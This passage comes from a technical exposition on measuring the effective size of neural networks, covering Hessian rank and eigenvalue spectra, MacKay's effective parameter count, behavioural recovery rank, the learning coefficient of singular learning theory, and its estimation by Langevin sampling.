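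The rank also can't exceed the number of inputs times the number of outputs. If a network has a million parameters and one output, a test on a thousand inputs will find at least 999,000 directions without curvature, whatever the network has learned.

### MacKay's count

A symmetric matrix such as H has d perpendicular directions, called eigenvectors, and the curvature along each is its eigenvalue. The rank is the number of nonzero eigenvalues. With inputs spread evenly over [0,3], the example has three nonzero eigenvalues, about 18.5, 0.96 and 0.31. In larger networks many eigenvalues are tiny but not zero, so the rank may count directions that hardly affect the loss.

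In 1992 David MacKay used a graded count that gives each eigenvalue h a weight between 0 and 1:

N_eff = Σ h / (h + α)

The reasoning is Bayesian. Before any data arrive, each parameter has variance 1/α. Data that produce a curvature h along a direction reduce the variance in that direction to 1/(h + α), so the variance falls by a fraction h/(h + α). Each direction counts as this fraction, which is almost 1 if the data determine the direction precisely and 0 if they don't constrain it.

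| Eigenvalue h | Contribution with α = 1 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.909 |
| 1 | 0.500 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 |
| Total | 2.41 of 4 |

The total depends heavily on α, falling from 3.91 at α = 0.001 to 0.60 at α = 100. If training used weight decay, its strength suggests a natural value for α, because a penalty of ½αw² corresponds to a prior variance of 1/α. The total also depends on the amount of data. In the Bayesian formula, h is the curvature of the loss summed over the data, so twice as much data of the same kind doubles every eigenvalue. For α = 1, this raises the total from 2.41 to 2.63, although the network is the same.

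Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, revived MacKay's count for deep networks under the name effective dimensionality. They trained ResNet18 image classifiers of many widths on CIFAR-100, a collection of small labelled photographs. As the width grew, the loss on new images fell, rose and fell again, a pattern called double descent. Among networks wide enough to bring the training loss close to zero, the count closely followed the loss on new images, though it was computed only from training data. Wider networks in this range had more parameters but a lower count.

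Maddox and colleagues computed the count from the 100 largest eigenvalues, so it could not exceed 100. This limit may be harmless when comparing networks, but the count doesn't estimate how many parameters a classifier actually uses.

They also examined a classifier with 2,181 parameters, few enough to compute every eigenvalue. It learned to classify 1,000 points on a plane. The loss looked constant in the 2,000 directions of lowest curvature. Moving the parameters by half the length of the whole parameter vector, within the 500 flattest directions, left every point's label unchanged. A move about a hundredth as long in the three most curved directions substantially changed the boundary between the classes.

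Some of this flatness follows from the amount of data alone. A thousand points with one output each can determine at most 1,000 directions, which leaves at least 1,181 without behavioural curvature. Maddox and colleagues expected this, since data can't determine many more parameters than there are observations.

### The spectra of trained networks

*Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) reports that many earlier studies found a spectrum, or list of all the eigenvalues, with a few large values and the vast majority at zero. Arjevani and Field (2020), in *Analytic Characterization of the Hessian in Shallow ReLU Models*, proved a version of this for two-layer ReLU networks trained to imitate another network. With d inputs and k units, where d is at least k, the Hessian has dk eigenvalues, and all but on the order of d of them concentrate near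 zero. Their proof covers certain families of poor minima, where training has stopped short of the best solution.

However, near-zero curvature is a much weaker condition than zero curvature. Geiger and colleagues measured the rank of the output gradients in networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They also included how the gradients change as the input moves slightly, so that the number of data points would not limit the rank. The rank equaled the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units, so the only exact degeneracy was the small amount that comes from rescaling. They found the same on random data.

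Counting only the large eigenvalues can instead underestimate the number of directions that the function depends on. *Depth, Not Data* (2026) works out the spectrum for deep linear networks under idealised conditions. If the weight matrices have rank r with nearly equal singular values, and the network has m inputs and n outputs, the matrix of output-gradient products has r(m + n − r) nonzero eigenvalues. This is the number of independent numbers needed to specify an m × n matrix of rank r, and it doesn't depend on the number of layers. But r² of these eigenvalues are larger than the rest by a factor of about the number of layers. With 100 inputs, 100 outputs and rank 10, 100 of the 1,900 nonzero eigenvalues stand out, so counting only those would miss about 95 per cent of the directions that the function depends on.

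The number of outliers may also reflect the task's labels more than anything else the network has learned. *Unifying Low Dimensional Spectra in Deep Learning* (2024) finds that one layer of a ReLU network trained on MNIST has 100 outlying eigenvalues, the square of the number of classes.

For language models, even obtaining the spectrum is difficult. The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers never write it down. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, instead compute its product with a chosen direction v from two ordinary gradients:

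Hv ≈ ( ∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv) ) / 2ε

Repeated products of this kind are enough to estimate how the eigenvalues are distributed, and Granziol and Juarev did so for models with up to 100 billion parameters. Rounding errors limit the precision, and Granziol and Juarev estimate the typical error of a product at about 10⁻⁵ with 32-bit numbers and about 10⁻² with the 16-bit format bfloat16. Eigenvalues much smaller than the error are indistinguishable from zero.

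*Importance-Guided Basis Selection for Low-Rank Decomposition of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a spectrum for a version of Llama 2-7B fine-tuned on mathematics, using the singular values of the weight matrices as coordinates instead of the individual weights. Most of the eigenvalues decline at least as fast as a power law. A sharper drop near the end may be due to rounding, because eigenvalues that should be exactly zero can come out slightly positive or negative. A power law has no gap to mark where the relevant directions end. The calculation also leaves out all interactions between layers, and Granziol and Juarev found that the errors in approximations of this type can be about as large as the quantity itself.

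### Rebuilding a network from its leading directions

Since the spectrum may offer no natural cut-off, Matveev and colleagues tie the count to performance. They sort the eigenvectors of the behavioural Hessian from most to least curved, and ask how many of them are needed to rebuild a network that works. Starting from a reference point θ_ref, they keep only the part of the trained parameters that lies along the first k eigenvectors:

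θ_k = θ_ref + Π_k(θ\* − θ_ref)

where Π_k is the projection onto those eigenvectors. The behavioural recovery rank is the smallest k for which the rebuilt network reaches a set level of performance, such as a test error below a given tolerance.

The main experiment uses tasks of known difficulty. A teacher, which is a random ReLU network with 10 inputs, 10 hidden units and 10 outputs, produces the correct answers. Student networks with 3 to 20 hidden units learn to imitate the teacher from 2,048 examples. Each additional hidden unit gives the student 21 more parameters (ten incoming weights, a bias and ten outgoing weights). Matveev and colleagues trained students on five different teachers and used zero as the reference point.

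While the student was narrower than the teacher, the recovery rank grew by 10.8 directions per added unit. Beyond the teacher's width, it grew by only 1.7. Going from 10 to 20 units therefore adds 210 parameters but only about 17 directions. When Matveev and colleagues used the data to estimate the width at which growth slows, rather than assuming it in advance, they got 9.5 units, with a 90 per cent interval from 8.6 to 11.3. Variants with other numbers of inputs and outputs, or with noise in the answers, gave estimates between 9.4 and 10.9.

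This is good evidence that, in a controlled setting, the count follows the difficulty of the task more closely than the size of the network. This pattern holds only at moderate tolerances. At the tightest ones, the recovery rank kept growing with width because many directions of slight curvature began to matter. Training time made less difference. For students at least as wide as the teacher, the average rank at one fixed tolerance rose by at most 25 directions after step 1,025 of 4,000, while the test error fell by a factor of ten to a thousand.

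Matveev and colleagues got a different result on MNIST, where they trained classifiers with two hidden layers of 32 to 160 units each (26,506 to 152,970 parameters in total). The recovery rank remained a small fraction of the parameter count but grew roughly in proportion to it. They interpret this as a sign that capacity still limits the networks, meaning that extra width adds directions that affect behaviour.

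However, these directions added little accuracy. The narrowest network classified 95.3 per cent of test images correctly and the widest 96.9 per cent. Other features of the experiment may have contributed to the growth. It used the random starting weights as the reference point, which weakened the flattening in the teacher-student setting. The behavioural loss also includes any change in the network's scores for the ten digits, even if the predicted digit stays the same. There was only one training run per width, and the highest accuracy threshold was 92 per cent, about what a linear classifier achieves. The MNIST result is too uncertain to show whether the count levels off on natural data.

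### Why pruning keeps more

Matveev and colleagues compared the recovery rank with three ways of pruning the same networks in one step, without retraining. One removed the smallest weights, another removed whole units, and the third removed the weights that a simplified version of the Hessian marked as least important. (How pruning methods work is a matter for compression.)

In the teacher-student experiments, the number of parameters that pruning had to keep continued to grow after the student became wider than the teacher. Matveev and colleagues also ordered the eigenvectors by curvature multiplied by the squared distance the trained parameters had moved along them. This roughly halved the recovery rank, further widening the gap between it and the number of parameters pruning kept. All three pruning methods kept more parameters than this lower rank at every width. Pruning also kept more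 parameters than the recovery rank on MNIST.

A likely reason is that an eigenvector can combine parameters from all the hidden units, while pruning can only delete individual weights or units, so it can't remove redundancy that is spread across many units. But part of the gap arose because the remaining weights weren't adjusted to compensate for the deletions. When Matveev and colleagues recalculated the best output weights after each deletion, the number of parameters left after removing whole units levelled off as the students widened, much as the recovery rank did. The two methods that delete single weights still kept more parameters in wider students.

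A low recovery rank doesn't give a compressed network either, because each eigenvector has as many entries as the network has parameters. The widest student has 430 parameters, so storing 50 of its eigenvectors would take 21,500 numbers.

### Rescaling changes the curvature

The best-known objection to curvature measures comes from Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. They were criticising the idea that networks generalise better when they lie at flat minima, where the loss curves only slightly. Rescaling a ReLU unit leaves the function unchanged but changes the Hessian to

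H′ = D⁻¹ · H · D⁻¹

where D is a diagonal matrix containing the factor by which each parameter was multiplied. Dinh and colleagues prove that, for a one-hidden-layer ReLU network at a minimum with some curvature, a suitable rescaling makes the largest eigenvalue as large as one likes.

In the ten-parameter example, changing unit 1's incoming weight, bias and outgoing weight from 1, −1 and 1 to 10, −10 and 0.1 leaves the network's function the same. But the nonzero eigenvalues change from 18.5, 0.96 and 0.31 to about 188, 1.06 and 0.11. A researcher who ignores eigenvalues below 0.2 would count three directions before the change and two after. The rank stays at 3, because multiplying a matrix by an invertible one doesn't change its rank.

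MacKay's count has a partial defence. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) points out that rescaling the parameters without also rescaling the regularisation changes the model. If u = kw replaces the parameter w, the curvature h becomes h/k² and the penalty ½αw² becomes ½(α/k²)u², so the ratio of h to α, and therefore the count, stays the same. In practice researchers use one α for all the weights, which makes the count depend on the scaling. Maddox and colleagues acknowledge this and compare only networks with the same parameterisation. Weight decay reduces the problem because it balances each unit's incoming and outgoing weights, which tends to select one scaling.

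Matveev and colleagues trained without weight decay, and the recovery rank is also sensitive to scaling. In the example, rebuilding the network from zero with all three curved directions gives only about 0.51·ReLU(x−1), a quarter of the correct slope, because the projection discards the trained parameters' component along the rescaling directions. Those directions have zero curvature, but the projection moves in a straight line, and over a long distance only a curved path leaves the outputs unchanged. If both units instead have incoming weight 0.84, bias −0.84 and outgoing weight 1.19, the network computes the same function and the procedure recovers it completely.

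Exact rank avoids the scaling problem, but it can still undercount the directions that matter. In the example, seven directions have no curvature, but only six are free, because the seventh moves the two kinks apart. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore use the rank of the Hessian only to obtain a lower bound on the learning coefficient, which also accounts for directions like the seventh.

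## The learning coefficient: size measured by low-loss volume

Moving the two kinks of the ten-parameter network apart raises the loss in proportion to the cube of the distance, so the loss is neither flat nor quadratic in that direction. The learning coefficient gives such a direction a fractional weight by measuring how much of the surrounding parameter space has low loss and how quickly that volume shrinks as the loss tolerance decreases.

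### A law for shrinking volumes

Take a small region around a minimum, and let V(ε) be the volume of the settings in it whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, use a law discovered by Sumio Watanabe, whose singular learning theory deals with models in which different parameters can give the same function. For small ε,

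V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, the whole number m is its multiplicity, and c is a constant. If m = 1, the logarithm drops out, and making ε a hundred times smaller makes the volume 100^λ times smaller. A low λ means many low-loss settings remain even when ε is small.

If the loss curves upwards in all d directions, the settings below the tolerance fill an ellipsoid. Each half-width is proportional to √ε, so the volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2. The amount of curvature affects only c. The quantity comparable to a parameter count is therefore 2λ.

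The table shows four losses with two parameters, each between −1 and 1, so the total area is 4.

| Loss | Area with loss below ε | λ | m | Area at ε = 0.01 | Area at ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | πε | 1 | 1 | 0.031 | 0.00031 |
| w₁² (w₂ is free) | 4√ε | 1/2 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.040 |
| w₁²w₂² | 4√ε + 2√ε · ln(1/ε) | 1/2 | 2 | 1.32 | 0.22 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 8ε^(1/4) − 4√ε | 1/4 | 1 | 2.13 | 0.76 |

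The third loss is zero along both axes, so its low-loss settings form a cross. Its Hessian at the origin is zero, so counting curved directions there gives zero, even though the low-loss area shrinks as ε does. Far from the centre, the arms of the cross are about as wide as the strip around the line w₁ = 0 in the second loss, and λ is the same for both. But the arms widen towards the centre, which adds the logarithm and makes m = 2. At ε = 0.0001, the cross covers more than five times the area of the strip.

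In the fourth loss, the arm along w₂ = 0 has a width proportional to ε^(1/4), and the other arm's width is proportional to √ε. As ε approaches 0, the wider arm shrinks more slowly and comes to contain almost all the area, so it alone determines λ.

For products of powers like these, λ is the smallest of the numbers 1/kᵢ, where kᵢ is the power of wᵢ, and m is the number of parameters that share this minimum. Other losses first need a change of coordinates that turns them into such a product. If the change distorts volumes by a factor u₁^h₁ · u₂^h₂ · …, the rule becomes

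λ = min (hᵢ + 1)/kᵢ

as Kurumadani (2026) sets out in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*. For w₁² + w₂², one can set w₁ = u and w₂ = uv. The loss becomes u²(1 + v²), and the factor in brackets is never zero, so it doesn't matter. The change of coordinates multiplies areas by |u|, so h = 1, k = 2 and λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as in the table.

A theorem by Hironaka guarantees that suitable coordinates exist whenever the loss is analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near every point. Finding these coordinates is usually impractical for a neural network. The calculation is easier when the loss is a sum of terms that share no parameters, because the terms' learning coefficients add. For example, w₁² + w₂⁴ has λ = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

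### The ten-parameter network

At the setting with two duplicate units and a dead one, six directions are free and don't affect the exponent. Three directions have ordinary curvature, and each adds 1/2 to the exponent. They correspond to the height of the flat part, the slope after the kink and the intercept of the sloping line.

In the remaining direction, moving each kink by δ costs 2δ³/9 for evenly spread inputs, so δ can grow to (9ε/2)^(1/3) before the loss reaches ε. The permitted range is proportional to ε^(1/3), and interactions with the other directions are too small to change this exponent. Multiplying the four ranges gives

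V(ε) ∝ (ε^(1/2))³ · ε^(1/3) = ε^(11/6)

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Half the parameter count | 5 |
| Half the codimension of the solution set | 2 |
| Learning coefficient λ | 11/6, about 1.83 |
| Half the rank of the Hessian | 3/2 |

The codimension is the number of parameters minus the dimension of the set of equivalent settings, here 10 − 6 = 4. The codimension counts the kink-splitting direction fully, the rank ignores it, and the learning coefficient counts it as two thirds of an ordinary direction (1/3 instead of 1/2).

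This value depends on having inputs arbitrarily close to the kink. With a finite dataset that has no input at x = 1, the kinks can move apart a little without changing any output. The loss is then flat along the seventh direction, and λ falls to 3/2. If one input lies exactly at x = 1, splitting the kinks changes the output there by δ, so the loss grows quadratically and λ = 2. With a thousand evenly spaced inputs, the kinks can move apart by only a few thousandths before the loss changes, and beyond that the loss is roughly cubic again. The exponent observed in practice therefore depends on the tolerance, which matters when estimating λ for real networks.

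The coefficient depends on the setting as well as the function. Suppose unit 1 supplies the whole slope of 2 and unit 2 gets a bias of −10, so it is dead on [0,3]. The network still computes 2·ReLU(x−1), but seven directions are now free and λ = 3/2. Replacing the duplicate with a dead unit has made the network slightly more degenerate. The global learning coefficient is the smallest local value among the best settings. Here it is 3/2, because describing the function takes three numbers wherever it occurs in parameter space.

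Rescaling a network's units makes many curvature measures unreliable, but it changes only the constant c in the volume law, not λ. Lau and colleagues prove more generally that any smooth, invertible change of parameters preserves λ.

The general volume law does not cover ReLU networks, because the kink in the ReLU makes them non-analytic. The value 11/6 therefore comes from calculating the volume directly. Along a straight line away from a minimum, an analytic loss starts to grow as an even power of the distance δ, such as δ² or δ⁴, and never as δ³.

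Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, gives a formula for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The proof divides the inputs into regions in which the same units are active and treats the network as linear within each region. For the example with its output offset added, the formula gives 3/2, which is the value for a dataset with a gap at the kink. The proof doesn't seem to account for how the regions move when the parameters change, and this movement produces the additional 1/3.

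### What λ predicts about Bayesian learning

Watanabe developed the learning coefficient to describe Bayesian learning, which doesn't select a single parameter setting. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a distribution over all settings, and reweights each setting by how probable it makes the data. Averaging that probability over the prior gives the marginal likelihood Z_n for n examples, and F_n = −log Z_n is called the free energy. A low free energy means that the model as a whole explains the data well. For large n,

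F_n ≈ n·L + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

where L is the average loss of the best setting, with the loss of an example defined as minus the logarithm of its predicted probability.

The volume law explains the form of this result. A setting whose average loss exceeds the minimum by K has its weight multiplied by e^(−nK), so most of the weight comes from settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum. This tolerance shrinks as the amount of data grows. The volume of these settings is V(1/n) ≈ c · n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1), and the negative logarithm of this volume gives the last two terms of the formula, plus a constant.

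For a model without degeneracy, the penalty is (d/2) log n, as in the Bayesian information criterion, a standard tool for choosing between statistical models. With ten parameters and a million examples, this penalty is about 69. If degeneracy lowers λ to 3/2, the penalty λ log n is about 21.

The coefficient also determines how well the learner predicts new data. Let G_n be the KL divergence between the true distribution and the learner's predictions after n examples. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, explain that its expected value equals the increase in expected free energy from one more example, apart from the unavoidable noise in the data. Since λ log(n + 1) − λ log n is about λ/n,

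E[G_n] ≈ λ/n

After a thousand examples, a model with λ = 3/2 would have an expected error of 0.0015, compared with 0.005 for a ten-parameter model without degeneracy.

Both formulas assume independent examples, a prior that is positive at the best settings, an analytic log-likelihood and a large n. The free-energy formula also requires all the best settings to predict the same distribution, and the λ/n result assumes the model can represent the true distribution exactly. The λ/n result describes predictions averaged over many settings, weighted by how well they explain the data, so it doesn't give the test error of the single network that ordinary training returns.

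For deep ReLU networks, Nagayasu and Watanabe instead prove an upper bound on the average free energy. If the inputs are bounded and a smaller ReLU network generated the data, the coefficient of log n is at most half that network's parameter count, however many surplus layers the trained model has. For example, a one-unit network that generates 2·ReLU(x−1) has four parameters, so the bound is 2. The true coefficient is 3/2, because rescaling makes one of the four parameters redundant. The corresponding bound on the prediction error also assumes that the error has a regular expansion in n.

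### A trade between loss and degeneracy

The free-energy formula also applies to separate regions of one network's parameter space. A region with a higher loss but a lower λ can have the lower free energy while data are scarce. As n grows, n·L outweighs λ log n, and the Bayesian learner shifts to the region with the lower loss.

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, calculated this for a network that has to represent six features in two dimensions. Superposition means representing more features than a layer has units by giving them overlapping directions. The network computes ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W is a 2 by 6 matrix and b holds six biases, so it has d = 18 parameters and d/2 = 9. Each input has one nonzero feature, and the network has to reproduce the input. The columns of W can be drawn as six arrows in the plane,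 and good settings arrange them as regular polygons.

| Arrangement | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, sixth feature ignored | 7 | 0.06874 |
| Pentagon, constant positive guess for the sixth feature | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

For the hexagon, the only free direction is rotating all the arrows together, so λ = (18 − 1)/2 = 8.5. The first pentagon has three more free directions, because the ignored feature's arrow can move a little in either dimension, and its negative bias can vary, without changing the output. This lowers λ by 3/2.

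The hexagon fits better but incurs an additional penalty of 1.5 · log n. In the probability model used here, the loss per example is half the squared error, so the hexagon's loss is lower by about 0.0103 per example. The two effects balance at roughly a thousand examples, though the constants left out of the formula could shift this number considerably. Chen and colleagues confirmed by sampling that the main transition predicted by their theory takes place. Even with ReLU units, the network's loss is analytic near these three arrangements, though not near the four-sided ones.

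### Exact values for other networks

Deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several matrices in a row, are the largest family with a complete formula. If the network has to reproduce a matrix of rank r, the first term in Aoyagi's formula for λ is r(m + n − r)/2, where m is now the number of inputs and n the number of outputs. This is half the number of independent values in a rank-r matrix of that size. If some layer is exactly r units wide, λ equals this term. Otherwise, the formula adds a term that depends on how far the layer widths exceed r.

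The table applies the formula to networks in which every layer is ten units wide, without biases.

| Matrices | Parameters | λ for rank 0 | λ for rank 4 | λ for rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 200 | 37.5 | 45.5 | 50 |
| 5 | 500 | 30 | 43 | 50 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 27.5 | 42.5 | 50 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 27.5 | 42.5 | 50 |

Adding matrices never raises λ, even though twenty matrices have twenty times as many parameters as one. For targets of low rank, λ falls at first and then levels off. A single matrix has λ = 50 whatever its rank, because its entries are the parameters and each one affects the output. Biases add a total of half the number of outputs to λ, however many layers have them.

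Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, also found that λ can fall as layers are added. They studied networks that reuse the same two weights and whose activation function is a power such as z². Their algorithm computes λ exactly for any loss that is a polynomial in two parameters, or is equivalent to one near the minimum. It covers only tiny models, but its exact values can be used to test approximate methods.

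For networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function, such as tanh or SiLU, Kurumadani derives an upper bound on λ from the number of surplus units. With one input, one output and no biases, surplus tanh units with small weights contribute

Σᵢ aᵢ · tanh(bᵢx) ≈ (Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ) · x − (Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ³) · x³/3 + …

The function stays unchanged only if every sum in brackets is close to zero. The later sums contain high powers of the small weights bᵢ, so they are already tiny and restrict the weights very little. As a result, k² surplus units add only k/2 to the bound. A hundred surplus units have 200 parameters, which would add 100 in a model without degeneracy, but here they add 5.

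If the network already has useful units, a surplus unit can also have nearly the same incoming weight as one of them and an outgoing weight a near zero. Small changes to the useful unit can then cancel the surplus unit's effect up to first order in the distance s between their incoming weights. The remaining effect is proportional to a·s², so the loss is proportional to a²s⁴, the fourth loss in the first table. The surplus unit therefore adds only 1/4 to the learning coefficient, compared with 1/2 when all its weights are at zero.

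The bound for tanh equals the exact value found in earlier work when there is one input, but it can be too high when there are several. For a linear network with ten inputs, ten hidden units and ten outputs that has to compute zero, the bound is 50 and the exact value is 37.5.

Graziani (2026), in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, gives a general rule for networks whose activation function is a power. Let D be the number of parameters minus the number of symmetry directions of the architecture, and R the rank of the output derivatives with respect to the parameters. If R = D at every parameter setting that computes the function, then λ = D/2. If R is smaller at a setting where no part of the architecture has collapsed, λ is at most (D + R)/4. This equals R/2 + (D − R)/4, so each direction without curvature, apart from the symmetries, adds at most 1/4 to λ,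 half as much as an ordinary direction. The kink-splitting direction of the ReLU network adds 1/3, because the loss along it grows as δ³ rather than δ⁴.

### How flat the loss is at a dead unit

Shirodkar (2026), in *Dead Directions*, a single-author preprint, describes flatness along a direction by an order k. At distance t from the minimum, the loss grows as t^(2k), so an ordinary curved direction has k = 1. Where the equivalent settings form a smooth surface, and one direction away from it has order k while the others are quadratic,

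λ = 1/(2k) + (number of quadratic directions)/2

The calculation for the ten-parameter network has the same form, with 2k = 3, although k is always a whole number in an analytic model.

In a second preprint, the source of the term "node-death", Shirodkar applies this to units whose incoming and outgoing weights have all fallen to zero. Suppose both sets of weights grow from zero in proportion to t. Near zero, the output of a ReLU or GELU unit is proportional to its input when the unit fires, and the outgoing weight contributes another factor of t. The unit's contribution to the network's output is therefore proportional to t², so the loss grows as t⁴ and k = 2. With the squared ReLU, the contribution is proportional to t³, so the loss grows as t⁶ and k = 3.

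To measure k in a trained network, Shirodkar moves the weights a distance t from their trained values along such a direction and records how fast the squared sensitivity of the predictions grows. It should grow as t^(2(k−1)). In a transformer block with GELU units, this gave 1.95, where the theory predicts 2. Changing one coordinate at a time gave 1.26, because the collapsed direction was a combination of many coordinates. Other researchers still need to confirm these results.

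The amount a collapsed unit adds to the network's λ depends on the volume of all its low-loss settings, so it can differ from the 1/(2k) found along a single line. For example, a GELU unit with no bias, one incoming weight w and one outgoing weight a, both near zero, adds about a·w·x/2 to the output. The loss is then proportional to a²w², the third loss in the first table. Along the diagonal a = w = t, it grows as t⁴, which would suggest a λ of 1/4. But λ is 1/2, because the low-loss settings form a cross around the lines a = 0 and w = 0, and the diagonal is only one line through that cross.

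For a ReLU unit, the discrepancy is in the opposite direction. If all inputs lie between 0 and 3 and w is negative, the unit never fires, and the outgoing weight can take any value. Half the settings near the collapsed one therefore leave the function unchanged, and their volume doesn't shrink as ε does. The unit therefore adds nothing to λ, and neither does a squared ReLU unit, despite its different order.

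## Estimating the learning coefficient in real networks

Exact values of λ are known only for linear networks and a few small nonlinear ones. For larger networks, Lau and colleagues introduced a method that samples small perturbations of the trained weights, averages the resulting rise in loss, and converts that average into an estimate of λ.

### From an average loss to an exponent

Let K be the amount by which a setting's loss exceeds that of the trained setting θ\*. If the volume of settings with K below ε is cε^λ, then settings with K near a given value occupy a volume proportional to K^(λ−1). Suppose we draw settings at random, with probability proportional to e^(−tK) for some large number t. Their average K is

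∫ K · K^(λ−1) · e^(−tK) dK / ∫ K^(λ−1) · e^(−tK) dK = λ/t

so multiplying the average rise in loss by t gives λ. Lau and colleagues set t = nβ, and their estimate is

λ̂ = nβ · ( average of L_n(θ) − L_n(θ\*) )

Here L_n is the average loss on the n training examples and β = 1/log n. The image dataset CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training examples, so log n is 10.8 and nβ is about 4,621. If the perturbed networks' loss is on average 0.01 higher than the trained network's, λ̂ is about 46.

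With β = 1, the draws would come from the ordinary Bayesian posterior, and the typical rise in loss would be about λ/n. Differences that small depend heavily on which examples are in the dataset. Setting β to 1/log n makes the typical rise log n times larger, so the particular examples matter less. It also makes n times the average loss equal nL + λ log n, which matches the leading terms of the free energy.

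### The sampler and its settings

The draws come from a random walk called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. It starts at θ\* and repeats one update:

θ ← θ − (η/2) · [ nβ · ∇L(θ) + γ · (θ − θ\*) ] + √η · noise

The term with the gradient ∇L moves the weights towards lower loss, and the term with γ pulls them back towards the start. The noise is a new vector of standard normal random numbers at each step. To save time, Lau and colleagues compute the gradient on a small batch of examples and reuse that batch's loss in the average. They discard the steps taken before the walk has spread out.

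A single direction with ordinary curvature h, along which the loss rises as ½hw², shows what γ does. With very small steps, the walk settles into a normal distribution with variance 1/(nβh + γ), and the direction adds

½ · nβh / (nβh + γ)

to λ̂. This is half of MacKay's count for that direction, with γ in place of α. With nβ = 4,621 and γ = 100, a direction with h = 1 adds 0.49, close to the ideal 1/2, but one with h = 0.01 adds only 0.16. A strong pull therefore hides directions of slight curvature. It also makes λ̂ depend on how the units are scaled, although λ itself does not, because γ penalises distance in the raw parameters.

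The step size η introduces two further errors. Finite steps inflate the variance in this direction by a factor of 1/(1 − ηH/4), where H = nβh + γ. The variance is 11 per cent too large when ηH = 0.4, and the walk diverges if ηH reaches 4. A short run, however, underestimates the variance, which takes about 1/(ηH) steps to build up. If H is 10,000 times smaller in the flattest direction that matters than in the steepest, a walk with ηH = 0.4 in the steepest direction needs about 25,000 steps to spread out in the flattest.

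| Setting | If too low | If too high |
|---|---|---|
| nβ | the loss rises far above the minimum | accidents of the dataset matter, and steps must shrink |
| Pull γ | the walk drifts to other solutions | weakly curved directions disappear from the estimate |
| Step size η | the walk spreads too slowly, and λ̂ is too low | λ̂ is too high, or the walk diverges |
| Number of steps | λ̂ is too low | only computing time is lost |

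Shirodkar objects that the method needs this tuning for every model and returns a single number that doesn't show which directions produced it. Lau and colleagues also note that they use the training data twice, to find θ\* and to estimate λ there, though they saw no harm from this in their experiments.

### Checks against known values

Deep linear networks are the natural test because a formula gives their λ exactly. Lau and colleagues tested their estimator on such networks with up to 100 million parameters and report that it was accurate.

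Such tests matter because no theorem guarantees that the random walk works on degenerate losses. Hitchcock and Hoogland reviewed the existing guarantees and found that they restrict the gradient's growth, typically to about linear. The loss of an N-layer linear network is a polynomial of degree 2N, so with two or more layers its gradient grows faster than linearly.

The loss w⁴ shows how this can go wrong. With nβ = 1,000, η = 0.001 and no pull, one step without noise moves w to w − 2w³. A walk at w = 0.1 moves only to 0.098, but a walk at w = 2 jumps to −14 and then to 5,474. A walk that starts near zero should almost never reach w = 1, where the probability density is lower than at zero by a factor of e^1000. The sampler can therefore be accurate near a minimum even though it fails far away. Hitchcock and Hoogland still regard explaining its success in practice as an open theoretical problem.

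Their benchmark compares five samplers on linear networks, also with up to about 100 million parameters. Unlike the earlier tests, it generates parameter settings of differing degeneracy within the same network, so a sampler can't rely on differences in architecture to tell them apart. The best of the five was a version of Langevin dynamics that uses RMSProp to scale each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients. One would expect this if the main difficulty is that no single step size suits both steep and flat directions.

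These results are good evidence that the sampling works in linear networks, but they don't show that it is equally accurate in networks with nonlinear units, where nobody knows the true learning coefficient.

### Image classifiers and language models

Lau and colleagues also estimated λ while training ResNet18 image classifiers on CIFAR-10. They varied the learning rate, the batch size and the momentum, which carries part of each update into the next. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum all gave lower estimates and higher test accuracy. Most of the training losses had fallen to about zero, so they could not have distinguished these networks on their own.

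The result shows that λ̂ responds to how a network was trained. This may be because the networks have more free directions, or because their curved directions are less curved. Plain gradient descent with learning rate s can't settle where the curvature exceeds 2/s, so a high learning rate rules out the sharpest minima. Lower curvature reduces nβh/(nβh + γ), and therefore λ̂, even if the exact λ stays the same. Measuring λ̂ at several values of γ and nβ would help distinguish the two explanations.

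Kurumadani describes work in which Hoogland and others estimated λ repeatedly while a transformer language model trained. They used changes in the estimate to divide training into stages, many of which coincided with interpretable changes in the model's internal structure and outputs. George Wang and others used a refined version of the estimate, which can be computed for a chosen subset of the weights, to track how attention heads specialise.

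When λ is tracked over training, changes in the estimate matter more than its absolute value. If the estimates are 20 per cent too low throughout, their plot still bends in the same places. The larger difficulty is that the definition of λ requires the network to be at a minimum, and in the middle of training it is not.

### Negative estimates

A learning coefficient can't be negative, but λ̂ can. Suppose the loss at the starting point is higher than at a nearby minimum by an amount Δ. If the walk finds that minimum and spreads out around it, its average loss is the minimum plus λ/(nβ), and the formula returns

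λ̂ ≈ λ − nβ · Δ

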